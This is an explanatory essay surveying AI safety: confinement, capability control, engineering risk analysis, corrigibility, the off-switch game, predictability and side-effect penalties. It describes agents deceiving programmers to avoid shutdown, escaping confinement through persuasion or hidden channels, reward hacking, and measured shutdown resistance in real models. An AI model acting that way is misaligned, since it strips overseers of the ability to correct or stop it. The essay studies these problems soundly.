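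Yampolskiy and Fox concede that the mathematics is difficult. They cite Löb's theorem, which, much like Gödel's result, is an obstacle to a machine approving its successor. Löb showed that if a formal system can prove, for some statement P, "if P is provable in this system, then P is true," it can also prove P. A machine that could prove this conditional for every P could therefore prove anything, including the false statement that a dangerous upgrade is safe.

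In practice, errors also become more common as a design grows more complex, and a single error could void the guarantee. A hardware fault could introduce an error even after the proof was complete.

Yampolskiy and Fox expect a machine that pursues a goal to help preserve it, because a later version with a different goal would be less likely to achieve the present one. They quote an illustration from Bostrom and Yudkowsky, in which Gandhi, who does not want to kill anyone, refuses a pill that would make him want to. But a machine with a slightly wrong goal would protect it just as carefully from engineers trying to correct it.

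### Human values or a locked box

The founding texts disagree about what sort of safety mechanism could work on a machine smarter than people. Yampolskiy and Fox reject constraints on behaviour because such a machine could get round them. They want it to have stable goals that reflect the whole range of human values, since pursuing one value alone could destroy the rest. A machine whose only goal was happiness, for example, might wire an electrical feed into the pleasure centres of people's brains.

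In the interview, Yampolskiy calls this approach impossible because, he argues, human values are too inconsistent and changeable to program into a machine. He also doubts that a machine would keep a friendly goal. Many people grow up believing that their purpose is to serve God and abandon that belief when they learn more, and a superintelligent machine might likewise dismiss its friendliness toward humans as a bias. Muehlhauser, a former Christian, replies that people lack the orderly design of a rational agent. A machine with that design would judge its actions by its goals and would have no reason to call a basic goal irrational. The examples of Gandhi and the lapsed believer support opposite predictions, and a machine's design would determine which of them it resembled.

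In other work, Yampolskiy favours confinement, which he treats as a computer security problem. The machine must not exchange information with the outside world, openly or through hidden channels, unless its keepers allow it. The keepers ask only "safe questions", which have a fixed set of answers that people could check without the machine's help.

For example, suppose a scientist has two possible cures for cancer, each of which would take three years to develop and test. She thinks they are equally likely to work and asks the machine which to try first. The answer needs only one bit per cure, which leaves little room for a hidden message, and neither cure can be a trick because a person invented both. If exactly one of them works, a correct answer saves her a year and a half on average. A wrong answer delays the cure by three years but doesn't prevent it.

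Confinement makes the machine less useful, because the scientist cannot safely ask it to invent a cure. Yampolskiy and Fox also treat it as a stopgap. A superhuman machine might talk its guards into releasing it, and even the tiny electrical currents in its circuits have some effect on the world outside. Their paper's two recommendations are consistent, since it proposes confinement before superhuman machines exist and human values afterward. But Yampolskiy's own view of human values, as he gave it in the interview, would rule out the second recommendation and leave no safety method once such machines exist.

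Yampolskiy and Fox also propose a safeguard outside the machine. They want review boards, like those for medical experiments, to examine AI research and to restrict or ban projects that could lead to general intelligence. Yampolskiy is again more pessimistic in the interview, where he says the first generally intelligent system might come out of somebody's garage.

### Bostrom's two kinds of control

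In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom divides possible solutions to the control problem into capability control, which limits what a system can do, and motivation selection, which shapes its goals.

Nick Bostrom's methods of capability control include boxing (confining the system), incentives (making good behaviour worthwhile), stunting (keeping the system slow or ignorant) and tripwires (shutting it down at the first sign of trouble). Yampolskiy's safe questions are a form of boxing. The economist Robin Hanson relied on something like incentives when he argued that people should care mainly whether robots obey a shared law, because law-abiding robots would trade with people instead of robbing them. Yampolskiy and Fox object that a machine far more powerful than the state would not be deterred by its punishments and would need nothing that people could sell.

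Under motivation selection, designers can write down the system's rules or goals, or give it such modest aims that it has little reason to interfere with the world. They can also direct it to work out what people would want on reflection, or start with a mind that already has decent motives and make it more intelligent. Yampolskiy and Fox suggest something like this last method for AI modelled on the human brain, where designers would need to keep its human values from decaying.

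Some methods are hard to classify. Yampolskiy and Fox treat Asimov's laws as constraints on behaviour, but Bostrom counts them as an attempt to specify motives. The classification depends on whether the robot wants to obey the laws or merely cannot break them, and their wording doesn't specify which.

Bostrom considers capability control a temporary aid at best, since a machine that must stay locked up forever is of limited use. Good motives would last longer but are harder to verify. Yampolskiy and Fox point out that a machine could signal kindness it does not have, and that such a signal would do more harm than good. This is a reason to combine capability control with good motives, so that confinement limits the damage while people find out whether the motives are sound.

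### What safety means to engineers

Safety engineers usually consider a system safe if it poses no unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment, which does not require proof that nothing can go wrong. *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025) describes this as the dominant definition in the field, though not the only one. The definition underlies IEC 61508, the international standard for safety-related electronic and programmable systems, and ISO 26262, the corresponding standard for road vehicles.

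Risk here combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity. Which risks are acceptable is a value judgement that differs between industries. *On the Safety of Machine Learning* (Varshney and Alemzadeh, 2016) notes that hundreds of thousands of people die in motor vehicles each year, compared with tens in commercial aircraft. These totals are not adjusted for how much people drive and fly, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that the public expects more safety from airlines than from motorists.

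In the engineering sense, an AI system's safety also depends on what people use it for and where. A chatbot that is safe for writing bedtime stories may be dangerous for advising nurses on drug doses.

By this standard, Yampolskiy asks for a great deal. He complains that engineers will at best produce a "probabilistically safe system", but air travel is also only probabilistically safe. His best defence is that a plane crash kills a planeload of people, while a superhuman machine might kill everyone, so even a very small probability would be unacceptable. That argument is about where to set the limit on risk, so it fits within the engineers' definition.

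### A small example with numbers

Suppose a hospital wants a robot to carry linen along its corridors. The figures below are invented, but the steps are the usual ones.

The engineers first identify hazards. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) cites Nancy Leveson, a pioneer of system safety, who defines a hazard as a state of the system that will lead to an accident if conditions around it are bad enough. If the robot collides with a patient, the collision is the accident, and the hazard is the robot moving towards somebody it has not detected. The engineers cannot stop patients from wandering into the corridor, but they can try to keep the robot out of that state.

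Next they analyse the risk. The robot makes 20,000 trips a year, and somebody steps into its path on one trip in 100, or 200 times a year. Its camera misses one person in 1,000, which gives 0.2 collisions a year. If one collision in ten causes a serious injury, the hospital can expect 0.02 serious injuries a year, or one every 50 years. The hospital has decided to accept no more than one every 1,000 years. Even at that rate, a manufacturer with 1,000 such robots in use would expect one serious injury every year.

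The engineers therefore have to reduce the risk to a twentieth of its present level. Slowing the robot down means that only one collision in 50 causes a serious injury. This is not enough, so they also add a laser scanner that detects 99 of every 100 people the camera misses.

| Design | Collisions per year | Serious injuries per year | One serious injury every |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original robot | 0.2 | 0.02 | 50 years |
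| Slower robot | 0.2 | 0.004 | 250 years |
| Slower robot with scanner | 0.002 | 0.00004 | 25,000 years |
| Same, but the scanner misses half the people the camera misses | 0.1 | 0.002 | 500 years |

In the last row, the two sensors tend to fail together, perhaps because both point straight ahead and miss a patient who has fallen to the floor. The robot then exceeds the limit again, although each sensor may have passed its own tests. It might be better to send the linen through a service passage that patients cannot enter.

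Engineers also have methods for deciding which problem to tackle first. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024) describes one called failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). Engineers list the ways each part of a system could fail, then score each failure by how severe, how likely and how hard to detect it would be. They commonly score from 1 to 10 and multiply the three scores. A dirty camera lens might score 8 × 4 × 5 = 160 and a flat battery 2 × 6 × 1 = 12, so engineers would deal with the lens first.

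### Varshney's definition and his four strategies

The figure of one missed person in 1,000 may have come from tests in a single hospital. Nobody may know the right figure for a children's hospital, where people are shorter and run about. *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (Varshney, 2016) includes this kind of ignorance in its definition of safety, which it takes from earlier engineering literature: the reduction of both risk and uncertainty about harmful events. Under risk, people know the probabilities and can calculate the expected harm, whereas under uncertainty they know the probabilities only in part or not at all.

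The distinction matters because ordinary machine learning deals only with risk. A developer chooses a loss function L, which measures how far a prediction h(x) is from the true answer y, and looks for the rule h with the smallest average loss over m training examples, (1/m) Σ L(h(xᵢ), yᵢ). This average can be misleading if the examples come from the wrong population or include too few rare cases. It is also a poor guide to results for small numbers of people. A diagnostic program that errs once in 100 cases has almost a 10 per cent chance of making at least one error among its first ten patients, which would mean an error rate of at least 10 per cent for that group.

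Varshney describes four strategies that engineers use to make systems safer, and he finds a counterpart for each in machine learning.

Inherently safe design removes a hazard. For example, an airship without hydrogen is safer than one with equipment to stop its hydrogen from igniting. In machine learning, Varshney recommends models that people can understand and inputs that cause the outcome, so that developers can find and remove accidental patterns. Varshney and Alemzadeh add that explaining an opaque model afterwards doesn't count as inherently safe design, because the explanation is not the rule that determines the model's output.

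Safety reserves allow for the unknown, as when an engineer designs a bridge to carry several times its expected load. Suppose a hospital group trains a diagnostic program mainly on city patients but may also use it in the countryside. Program A makes 2 errors per 100 city patients and 12 per 100 rural ones, while program B makes 5 in either place. The best possible programs would make 2 in the city and 4 in the countryside. If nine-tenths of the data come from the city, A averages 3 errors per 100 patients and B averages 5, so ordinary training selects A. Varshney's method instead divides each program's errors by the lowest number possible in each setting, and scores the program by its highest ratio. A scores 12/4 = 3 in the countryside and B scores 5/2 = 2.5 in the city, so the method selects B.

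A system with safe fail remains safe when it breaks down. Electrical fuses work this way, as do the dead man's switches that stop a train if its driver collapses. A model can fail safely by declining to predict and passing the case to a person. Developers often set it to do so when a case lies near the boundary between two answers, but Varshney warns that this is the wrong test for unusual cases. Where there were no training examples, the boundary is little more than a guess, so a case far from it may look certain when it is not.

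Procedural safeguards are measures outside the core design, such as audits, training and posted warnings. Varshney suggests publishing code and data so that outsiders can look for dangers, and using software that guides inexperienced users through setting up a model.

Of Varshney's strategies, safe fail is the closest to Yampolskiy's confinement, since both assume that something may go wrong and try to limit the damage. But unlike a fuse, an AI system might look for ways to avoid being shut off. Varshney's strategies guard against ignorance and bad luck, and they have not been tested against a system that tries to defeat them.

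### How "safety" has widened

Varshney applied his definition only to outcomes bad enough to count as harm. His 2016 examples of harmless uses included choosing the top story on a news site. Some researchers now treat similar choices as a safety problem, because a feed that keeps people scrolling may also make them anxious or lonely.

Fearnley and Habli call such changes "concept creep", a term that the psychologist Nick Haslam coined for the gradual widening of ideas about harm. A concept creeps vertically when it expands to cover milder cases, and horizontally when it expands to cover new kinds of cases. "Bullying", for example, used to mean repeated and intentional aggression by stronger children against weaker ones. It crept vertically to include single or unintended acts, and horizontally to include adults at work and messages online.

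Safety engineers traditionally counted death, injury and severe psychological damage as harm to health. Fearnley and Habli argue that in AI, "safety" has crept vertically to include moods and emotional well-being, and horizontally to include systemic injustice, such as biased hiring software, and existential risk.

Fearnley and Habli's evidence for the milder harms and for injustice is persuasive, though they rely on selected examples and do not measure how common each usage is. Existential risk fits their argument less well, because killing everyone is the most severe possible harm to human health and the old definition already covers it. They reply in effect that the term also includes the loss of human agency and of the capacity to create value, which are new concerns. "Creep" also suggests that AI researchers stretched a settled engineering concept, but Yampolskiy was writing about extinction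 when he first proposed AI safety engineering. It seems more likely that people with different concerns used the same word and that their uses later merged.

Fearnley and Habli do not say whether the change is good overall, but they see two benefits. The first is that risk management can now cover people and institutions as well as data and code. The second is that developers have more reason to specify which harms they mean when they write a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. This second benefit depends on somebody insisting that they do, because a vague word also makes it easier to leave the harms unstated.

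The problems Fearnley and Habli name include overload and quarrels within the field. After the British government's AI safety summit in 2023, the Oxford philosopher John Tasioulas complained that its declaration had stretched safety to include "pretty much all values under the sun". The journalist Reed Albergotti imagined the American workplace safety agency also having to prevent discrimination and look after laid-off workers. Fearnley and Habli also warn of "safetywashing", presenting general improvements in a model's abilities as improvements in safety.

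### Safety as a property of the whole system

Some safety engineers object more to where AI researchers look for the causes of harms than to the range of harms they consider. Leveson's central lesson, as Dobbe presents it, is that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. A part is reliable if it does its job consistently, but the safety of the whole system depends on how its parts, the people and the surroundings interact.

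*AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) points out that a facial recognition system may work perfectly and still cause grave harm if the people using it want to persecute a minority. It also notes that weather forecasts are often wrong, but flying remains safe because pilots receive fresh measurements and train for sudden changes. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), whose title refers to a common measure of a model's accuracy, likewise stresses that accidents can happen when no component has failed.

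A fatal crash in Florida in 2016 nearly fits this description. A Tesla on Autopilot drove into a lorry crossing the highway, and neither the car nor its driver, Joshua Brown, braked. American accident investigators found that Tesla had not designed the system to recognise a lorry crossing in front of it, and that the design let drivers stop paying attention for long periods. Blaming the driver would therefore miss much of the cause. Dobbe concludes that the makers should either enable the system to detect such predictable dangers or restrict it to places where its errors cannot be dangerous.

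The linen robot could become more dangerous in the same way. Once the staff expect it to stop, they may step in front of it on one trip in 20 instead of one in 100. The risk would then be five times as high, even though every component worked as before.

Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Dobbe make a similar argument about software that predicts crime. Even if developers adjust such a model to make its outputs fair by some statistical measure, police who still patrol some neighbourhoods more heavily will make more arrests there. Those arrests become the data for the next model, so correcting the model alone cannot break the cycle.

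System-safety engineers describe the whole control process. A controller, whether human or machine, needs a goal that includes the safety constraints, a means of acting, feedback about what is happening and an accurate model of the process it controls. Dobbe applies this to a scandal in the Netherlands, where the authorities wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of childcare benefit fraud, partly based on a risk classification system. The system used illegitimate inputs, had no safeguards and took no account of what a false accusation would do to a family. Some parents lost their homes. An analysis that included the families could have identified false accusations as a hazard in advance.

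In his 2025 paper, Dobbe criticises the *International AI Safety Report*, a survey by 96 experts, for defining a safe AI system mainly as one that avoids harmful outputs. In his view, this describes the reliability of a component. He also calls "safe general-purpose AI" an oxymoron, because nobody can state safety requirements for a product without knowing its use, and he recommends simpler, more specialised models for safety-critical work.

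Dobbe is right that good outputs do not make a system safe, but his conclusion goes too far. Some outputs, such as working instructions for a nerve agent, would be dangerous in almost any setting, so developers can reasonably try to prevent them in the model itself. Electricians likewise install standard fuses without knowing what every household will plug in, because a fuse reduces the danger even though it doesn't make the house safe.

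### What changes when the machine learns

In reply to the system-safety engineers, AI researchers such as Gabriel and colleagues accept that some of the older methods are useful but argue that developers cannot rely on them alone. Software safety engineering assumes that people have explicitly programmed the structure that controls a system's behaviour. In a learned system, that structure consists of numerical weights that nobody wrote and hardly anyone can interpret. Engineers cannot easily check whether it covers every case, or trace an error to one part and repair it without disturbing others. New abilities may also appear unpredictably during training.

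This is a serious problem for FMEA, which depends on dividing a system into parts and asking how each could fail. It is less serious for system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which looks for unsafe interactions and feedback between a system and its surroundings. STPA can already include people, such as pilots and nurses, whose behaviour nobody programmed either. Engineers cannot inspect a pilot's brain, but they can require training, a co-pilot and a limit on working hours. According to Gabriel and colleagues, a survey of machine-learning researchers found that FMEA and STPA could in principle help assess AI risks, but it was unclear whether anyone had used them in practice.

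The comparison with pilots is limited because airlines have long experience of how pilots get tired and make mistakes, while a developer may replace an AI model within months with one that fails differently. An analyst using STPA also has to list the unsafe actions a controller might take. This is feasible for a robot that can only drive and stop, but much harder for an assistant that can write programs, send messages and use other people's software.

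Gabriel and colleagues also discuss the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", which holds that some accidents are unavoidable in sufficiently complex systems, even unintelligent ones, because their parts interact in more ways than anyone can track. The practical implication is that AI should be made easier to interpret, restricted in its autonomy and speed, and kept out of functions on which society depends. Yampolskiy reached a similar recommendation because he fears a machine that gets around every barrier, and he has since argued that people cannot reliably predict what a smarter system will do.

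## Control, predictability and unintended side effects

In its engineering meaning, AI safety aims to make systems controllable, predictable and free of unintended side effects. A system is under control if people can direct, correct and stop it for as long as it runs, and if it does nothing to take that power away from them. It is predictable if people can tell in advance, to a stated accuracy, what it will do or how its work will turn out. It is free of unintended side effects if it changes only what somebody asked it to change or what the task requires it to change.

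A machine can be controllable, predictable or free of unintended side effects without having either of the other two properties. A learner driver's car with a second brake pedal is under control because the instructor can stop it, but nobody knows what it will do at the next roundabout, and it may scrape a parked van. A lit firework is predictable, but nobody can stop it, and its noise wakes people nearby. A space probe that selects which rocks to photograph while out of radio contact disturbs nothing, but its makers can neither steer it nor predict its selections.

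### Four ways to stop a car

*On Controllability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) distinguishes four kinds of control using the example of a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop. Under explicit control, the car stops at once, even in the middle of a highway. Under implicit control, it stops at the first safe place. Under aligned control, it guesses that the passenger needs a toilet and drives to the next rest stop. Under delegated control, it stops at a gym without waiting for an order, because it thinks the passenger would benefit from a workout.

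Yampolskiy concludes that no arrangement gives people both control and safety. People in charge may give foolish or malicious orders, and a machine in charge leaves people subject to its decisions. He describes these two extremes fairly, but implicit control seems a good answer for a car, which obeys and uses its own judgement only to avoid a crash. He is mainly concerned with machines far more intelligent than people, which might use their judgement much more widely. Even with a car, though, somebody has to decide how much judgement it may use in obeying an order such as "stop".

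### Corrigible systems

The control heading of the 2015 priorities included research on systems that would not resist correction. The main paper on the subject, *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015), came from MIRI and Oxford that January. It defines a corrigible system as one that cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention, despite the usual incentives to resist. Such a system must at least tolerate its creators' attempts to alter it or turn it off, and preferably help, and it must not deceive or manipulate them. It should repair safety measures that break, or at least report the damage. It must also preserve its creators' ability to correct it as it changes itself or builds new systems.

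Obedience alone would not be enough to keep a machine under human control. A machine that persuades its programmers never to press the shutdown button has disobeyed no order, but they have lost control of it. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) likewise describes corrigibility as following a human overseer's instructions without inappropriately influencing the overseer.

Soares and colleagues study the shutdown button as a small model of the whole problem. An agent acts, its programmers press the button or don't, and the agent acts again. The agent maximises a score that rewards its ordinary work if they don't press the button and rewards shutting down if they do. The difficulty is deciding how many points a shutdown should earn.

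Suppose an agent's work is worth 10 points and there is an even chance that the programmers will press its shutdown button. If shutting down is worth nothing, the agent expects 5 points. It would do better to deceive the programmers so that they never press the button, even if the deception reduces its score from 10 to 9. If shutting down is worth 20 points, the agent expects 15, and it can get 20 by making sure that they do press the button, perhaps by doing something harmful on purpose. The agent gains nothing by interfering only when shutting down is also worth 10.

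A fixed reward of 10 would not work for long, because the value of continuing changes with the agent's luck. Stuart Armstrong, a co-author of the paper, had proposed utility indifference, a technique that adjusts the shutdown reward so that the agent always expects the same score whether or not anyone presses the button. Soares and colleagues show that a version of this technique removes the incentives in the example above but creates new ones.

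In one illustration, an agent earns 10 points if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so watching the toss is worth 5 points on average. But the agent could build a small arm that presses its shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only after heads, so carrying on would be worth 10 points. The adjustment would raise the value of shutdown to 10 as well, so the agent builds the arm. An agent that couldn't reach its button might instead do something destructive whenever it was unlucky, so that its programmers would press the button.

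The agent also has no reason to keep what it creates under control. Suppose it writes software for heavy machinery on a building site, and making the machines obey the shutdown button would take slightly longer. It will leave this feature out, however dangerous that is, because the adjustment compensates it for whatever it would lose in a shutdown.

Soares and colleagues found no solution that met all their requirements, and they called the problem "wide-open". They rejected adding a penalty for deception, because the agent would still have a reason to mislead people and would look for ways to do so that the penalty did not cover. They compared this remedy to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element to compete with the heating coil. In Bostrom's terms, they wanted to select the machine's motives rather than limit its capabilities. Their results apply to agents that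 maximise a numerical score, and the researchers suggested that a solution may require abandoning that framework.

### The off-switch game

A Berkeley group that included Stuart Russell tried a different approach, in which the machine does not know exactly what it should maximise. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that is meant to do what is best for a person but is unsure whether a planned action would be good for her. It can act immediately without consulting her, switch itself off, or tell her its plan and wait for her to either let it proceed or switch it off.

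Suppose the robot thinks the action has a 0.8 probability of being worth +10 to her and a 0.2 probability of being worth −20. Acting immediately has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4, and switching itself off is worth 0. If she always judges correctly, waiting for her decision is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8, because she will stop the action exactly when it would hurt her. The robot therefore does best by leaving its off switch alone.

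Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove this in general. If the person is perfectly rational, the robot never gains by disabling the switch, and it loses by doing so whenever it is unsure whether the action is good or bad. Her decision gives the robot information that can help it but never hurt it.

But people make mistakes. If she makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, either blocking a good action or allowing a bad one, waiting is worth 0.8 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.2 × 20 × *e*, or 8 − 12*e*.

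| Probability that she errs | Value of acting immediately | Value of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 8 |
| 1 in 10 | 4 | 6.8 |
| 1 in 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 in 2 | 4 | 2 |

If she errs more than one time in three, the robot does better by ignoring her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give an example where ignoring a person is right: a car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not give the toddler an off switch. In their model of human error, people err less often when more is at stake, so deferring to them is safer than a constant error rate would suggest.

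The robot's confidence also matters. If it thinks the action has a 99 per cent chance of being good, acting is worth 9.7 and waiting is worth 9.9 − 10.1*e*, so it should stop deferring once she errs more than about one time in 50. If it is certain that the action is good, any chance that she will err gives it a reason to act without her. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar result for several models of human error: a robot will disable its switch if it is certain about what the person wants and she is not fully rational. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) explains that a robot can also be too uncertain, which gives it a strong incentive to wait for approval and makes it too inefficient to be useful. For example, a cleaning robot that asks about every crumb is fully under its owner's control but saves its owner little work.

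This limitation is worrying because people most need an off switch when a machine is confident and wrong. Soares and colleagues had already described such a case. Suppose programmers tell a system to maximise people's inner satisfaction but leave it uncertain about how. It might study whether opiates or stimulants work better, and still resist anyone who tried to turn it off before it drugged them. Uncertainty about the details does not help when the mistake is in the part of the goal that the programmers fixed. The off-switch game avoids this by assuming that the robot's goal is whatever is good for the person and that it treats her decision as evidence about that, but working out how to give a real machine such a goal is a large part of the problem.

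The philosopher Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, suggests another possible basis for obedience. His dog will drop something when asked, even if it would rather eat it. Thorstad explains this by distinguishing what the dog prefers in general from what it prefers given that somebody has asked it to stop, so the dog can obey without doubting that the thing is delicious. A machine with such preferences could accept shutdown even when confident that its plan was good, though somebody would still have to train it to have them.

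### Testing whether models accept shutdown

By 2026 researchers had tested the behaviour of real models. Thorstad describes the most comprehensive test, in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen leading models a series of mathematics problems. Partway through, they told each model that asking for the next problem would shut it down. They counted a model as resisting shutdown if it still managed to answer later problems. The three most capable models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) resisted 88 to 95 per cent of the time.

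The researchers then told the models to comply with shutdown. Resistance fell to 0 per cent for GPT-5 and 2 per cent for o3, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4's resistance was still 67 per cent when they said that shutdown came before the current task, and it fell to 2 per cent only when they said that the instruction took priority over any other.

Thorstad gives four reasons not to infer from this that future systems will resist shutdown when a catastrophe is at stake. First, nothing in the test would have caused serious harm. Second, it was a single study of a single task. Third, most of the resistance that remained after the first clarification came from one model. Fourth, a team at Google DeepMind eliminated the resistance in three leading models by telling them how to shut themselves down, or by explaining that a more capable system would replace them. One might expect that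 explanation to increase resistance in a system that was trying to preserve itself.

These are good reasons to think that conflicting instructions confused the models, and that the models had no strong drive to survive. For an engineer, the result is still bad, because a shutdown command, like the emergency stop on a factory press, has to work even when the person using it has no time to explain why. The test also covered only part of control. It measured whether the models cooperated with shutdown, but the operators could have cut the power whatever the models did. Cooperation matters more as people rely on systems that are harder to switch off from outside.

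Thorstad also criticises the theoretical argument that almost any goal gives a machine a reason to avoid shutdown. He points out that staying active may help with one goal, but a machine can have many goals, and one of them might be to respect people's wishes. Whether it resists shutdown then depends on how it weighs these goals. His objection shows that resistance is not inevitable, but not that developers can instil the right goals or weight them correctly.

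### Predicting a smarter machine

In *Unpredictability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2019) argues that people cannot precisely and consistently predict the specific actions of a system more intelligent than they are, even if they know its final goals. His proof is short:

1. Suppose a person could accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligent system.
2. That person could then make the same decisions as the system.
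3. The person would therefore be as intelligent as the system.
4. But a superintelligent system is, by definition, more intelligent than any person, so the supposition is false.

The argument is persuasive for chess, because anyone who could predict a grandmaster's every move could play as well as the grandmaster by making those moves. But the argument only rules out predicting every decision. It might still be possible to predict most decisions, or the important ones. Even a beginner can often predict that a grandmaster will take an undefended queen.

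The second step also leaves out ways of predicting a machine without matching its intelligence. An engineer could run an identical copy of a program on the same inputs and look at the output. Yampolskiy mentions that running a complex program may be the only way to find out what it will do. The copy would therefore have to run somewhere it could do no harm, and the engineer would have to know the inputs in advance, which is easy for a chess position but hard for a robot in a busy street.

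The more important objection is that people can predict outcomes without predicting actions. The developers of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, did not know which moves it would make, but they knew it would try to win, and it won. Yampolskiy cites Arbital's name for this situation, "Vingean uncertainty", after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. As a system becomes more intelligent, people become less confident about its exact actions and more confident about the result. Some results are also impossible at any level of intelligence, such as turning lead into gold with ordinary chemical reagents.

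Yampolskiy accepts much of this. He says statistical predictions can still be better than chance, and concludes that unpredictability rules out perfectly safe AI but not safer AI.

But predicting the outcome is enough only if something else limits the side effects. In chess, the rules do this by restricting what can happen between the first move and checkmate. Yampolskiy points out that there are countless ways to reach any desirable state of the world, and that most of them are unsafe. A city that asks a very capable machine to clear a traffic jam might be confident that the road will be empty by noon without knowing what will happen to the cars.

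### Measuring whether failures are predictable

Reliability engineers ask a more modest question about predictability, namely whether a system can recognise when it is likely to fail. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) answers it by comparing an agent's stated confidence with its results. An agent is well calibrated if, for example, it succeeds at 80 per cent of the tasks for which it reports 80 per cent confidence.

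Calibration alone is not very useful. An agent that completes seven tasks in ten and reports 70 per cent confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, but its user cannot tell which results to check. Rabanser and colleagues therefore also measure whether an agent reports more confidence in its successes than in its failures. One of their scores combines both measures by subtracting the average of (*c* − *y*)² from 1, where *c* is the stated confidence and *y* is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The agent that always reports 70 per cent scores 0.79. An equally capable agent that reports 95 per cent for each success and 5 per cent for each failure scores 0.9975, and its user can redo the tasks rated at 5 per cent.

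Consistency can be treated as a quality separate from success. If an agent completes a task in a share *p* of repeated attempts, its consistency on that task can be defined as (2*p* − 1)². An agent that succeeds half the time scores 0, while one that fails every time scores 1 because it is predictable, though useless.

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models, released over 24 months, on two benchmarks. The models had become considerably better at the tasks but only slightly more reliable, and consistency and predictability needed the most work. Two benchmarks are a narrow basis for a claim about agents in general, and *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) warns that the ranking of agents can change with the choice of tasks. It also notes that averages are misleading because most failures of agents are harmless while a few are catastrophic. Rabanser and colleagues address this by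 excluding their safety score from the overall average, since an agent that behaves well 99 per cent of the time might cause a disaster in the remaining 1 per cent.

These results do not settle Yampolskiy's question, because an agent could predict its chance of success exactly and still reach its goal by a route nobody expected. For most present uses, though, knowing when to check a result is more helpful than knowing every step that led to it.

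### Accidents and the cleaning robot

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) shifted attention from superintelligence to accidents in machine learning. They define an accident very broadly, as a case in which a designer had an objective or task in mind but the system produced harmful and unexpected results. They note that reducing such risks is often called "AI safety" in public discussions, a use much closer to the engineering meaning than to the previous year's agenda. They support work on privacy, fairness, economics and policy, but treat it as a different subject.

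Their five research problems differ in where the design goes wrong. They illustrate each with a robot that cleans an office.

| Problem | What the robot might do | Source of the trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | Knock over a vase because it can clean faster that way | The objective leaves out things people care about |
| Reward hacking | Disable its own vision so that it finds no mess | The objective has a loophole |
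| Scalable oversight | Throw away a stray phone as if it were a sweet wrapper | Asking people about every case costs too much |
| Safe exploration | Try putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet | The robot learns by trial and error |
| Distributional shift | Clean a factory floor as if it were an office | The robot works in a setting unlike its training |

The designer could penalise the robot for breaking the vase, but the robot could also damage the walls or short out a socket, and nobody can list every such possibility. Amodei and colleagues therefore suggest penalising change to the environment in general. They expect unplanned changes to be bad on average, because people have already arranged their surroundings more or less as they like them.

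### Setting the penalty

A simple version of this idea gives the agent a score of R − λd, where R is the task reward, d is the agent's impact on its surroundings and λ is the penalty per unit of impact. Suppose a robot can take a fast route with a reward of 10 and an impact of 1, take a slow route with a reward of 9 and an impact of 0.1, or do nothing.

| λ | Fast route | Slow route | Doing nothing | Choice |
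|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9.5 | 8.95 | 0 | Fast route |
| 10 | 0 | 8 | 0 | Slow route |
| 100 | −90 | −1 | 0 | Doing nothing |

The fast route scores higher than the slow one when 10 − λ > 9 − 0.1λ, which is when λ is below about 1.1. The slow route scores higher than doing nothing when λ is below 90. Between those values, the robot takes the slow route, giving up a tenth of its reward to avoid nine-tenths of the damage.

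A wide range of λ values works here, but a designer will not usually know the range in advance. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, suggest starting with a high value and lowering it until the agent does something useful. In the example, the robot would not move at first, and the first useful behaviour the designer found would be the slow route. If the designer started from zero, the robot would break the vases first. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) instead adjusts λ while the system runs, to limit the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. That guarantee suits small, frequent harms but is much less useful if the first bad outcome is irreversible.

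### Impact compared with what?

The formula also needs a baseline from which to measure d. Amodei and colleagues noticed that if the baseline is the starting state, which seems the natural choice, an agent penalised for any departure from it would resist all change, including changes made by people.

*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) demonstrated that penalising an agent for departures from the starting state can make it interfere with events unrelated to its task. In a simulated restaurant, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry customer. Because eating the sushi is irreversible, the agent takes the dish off the belt before the customer can eat it.

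A second option is to compare the world with what would have happened if the agent had never acted. The agent then no longer stops the customer from eating, but it may undo its own work. In another simulation, the agent earns a reward for saving a vase that is about to fall off the end of a belt. The vase would have broken without the agent, so an intact vase counts as a continuing impact. To remove that impact, the agent collects its reward and then puts the vase back on the belt to break.

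Like Turner and colleagues, Krakovna and colleagues prefer to compare each action with doing nothing at that moment. The agent is then penalized only once for moving the vase and has no reason to undo the rescue. But this baseline can miss delayed effects, because a vase that the agent has just put on a belt is still intact. The designers therefore have to project both futures forward and compare them. Doing nothing may also cause harm, as Amodei and colleagues point out, for example if a robot suddenly stops acting while it is carrying a heavy box.

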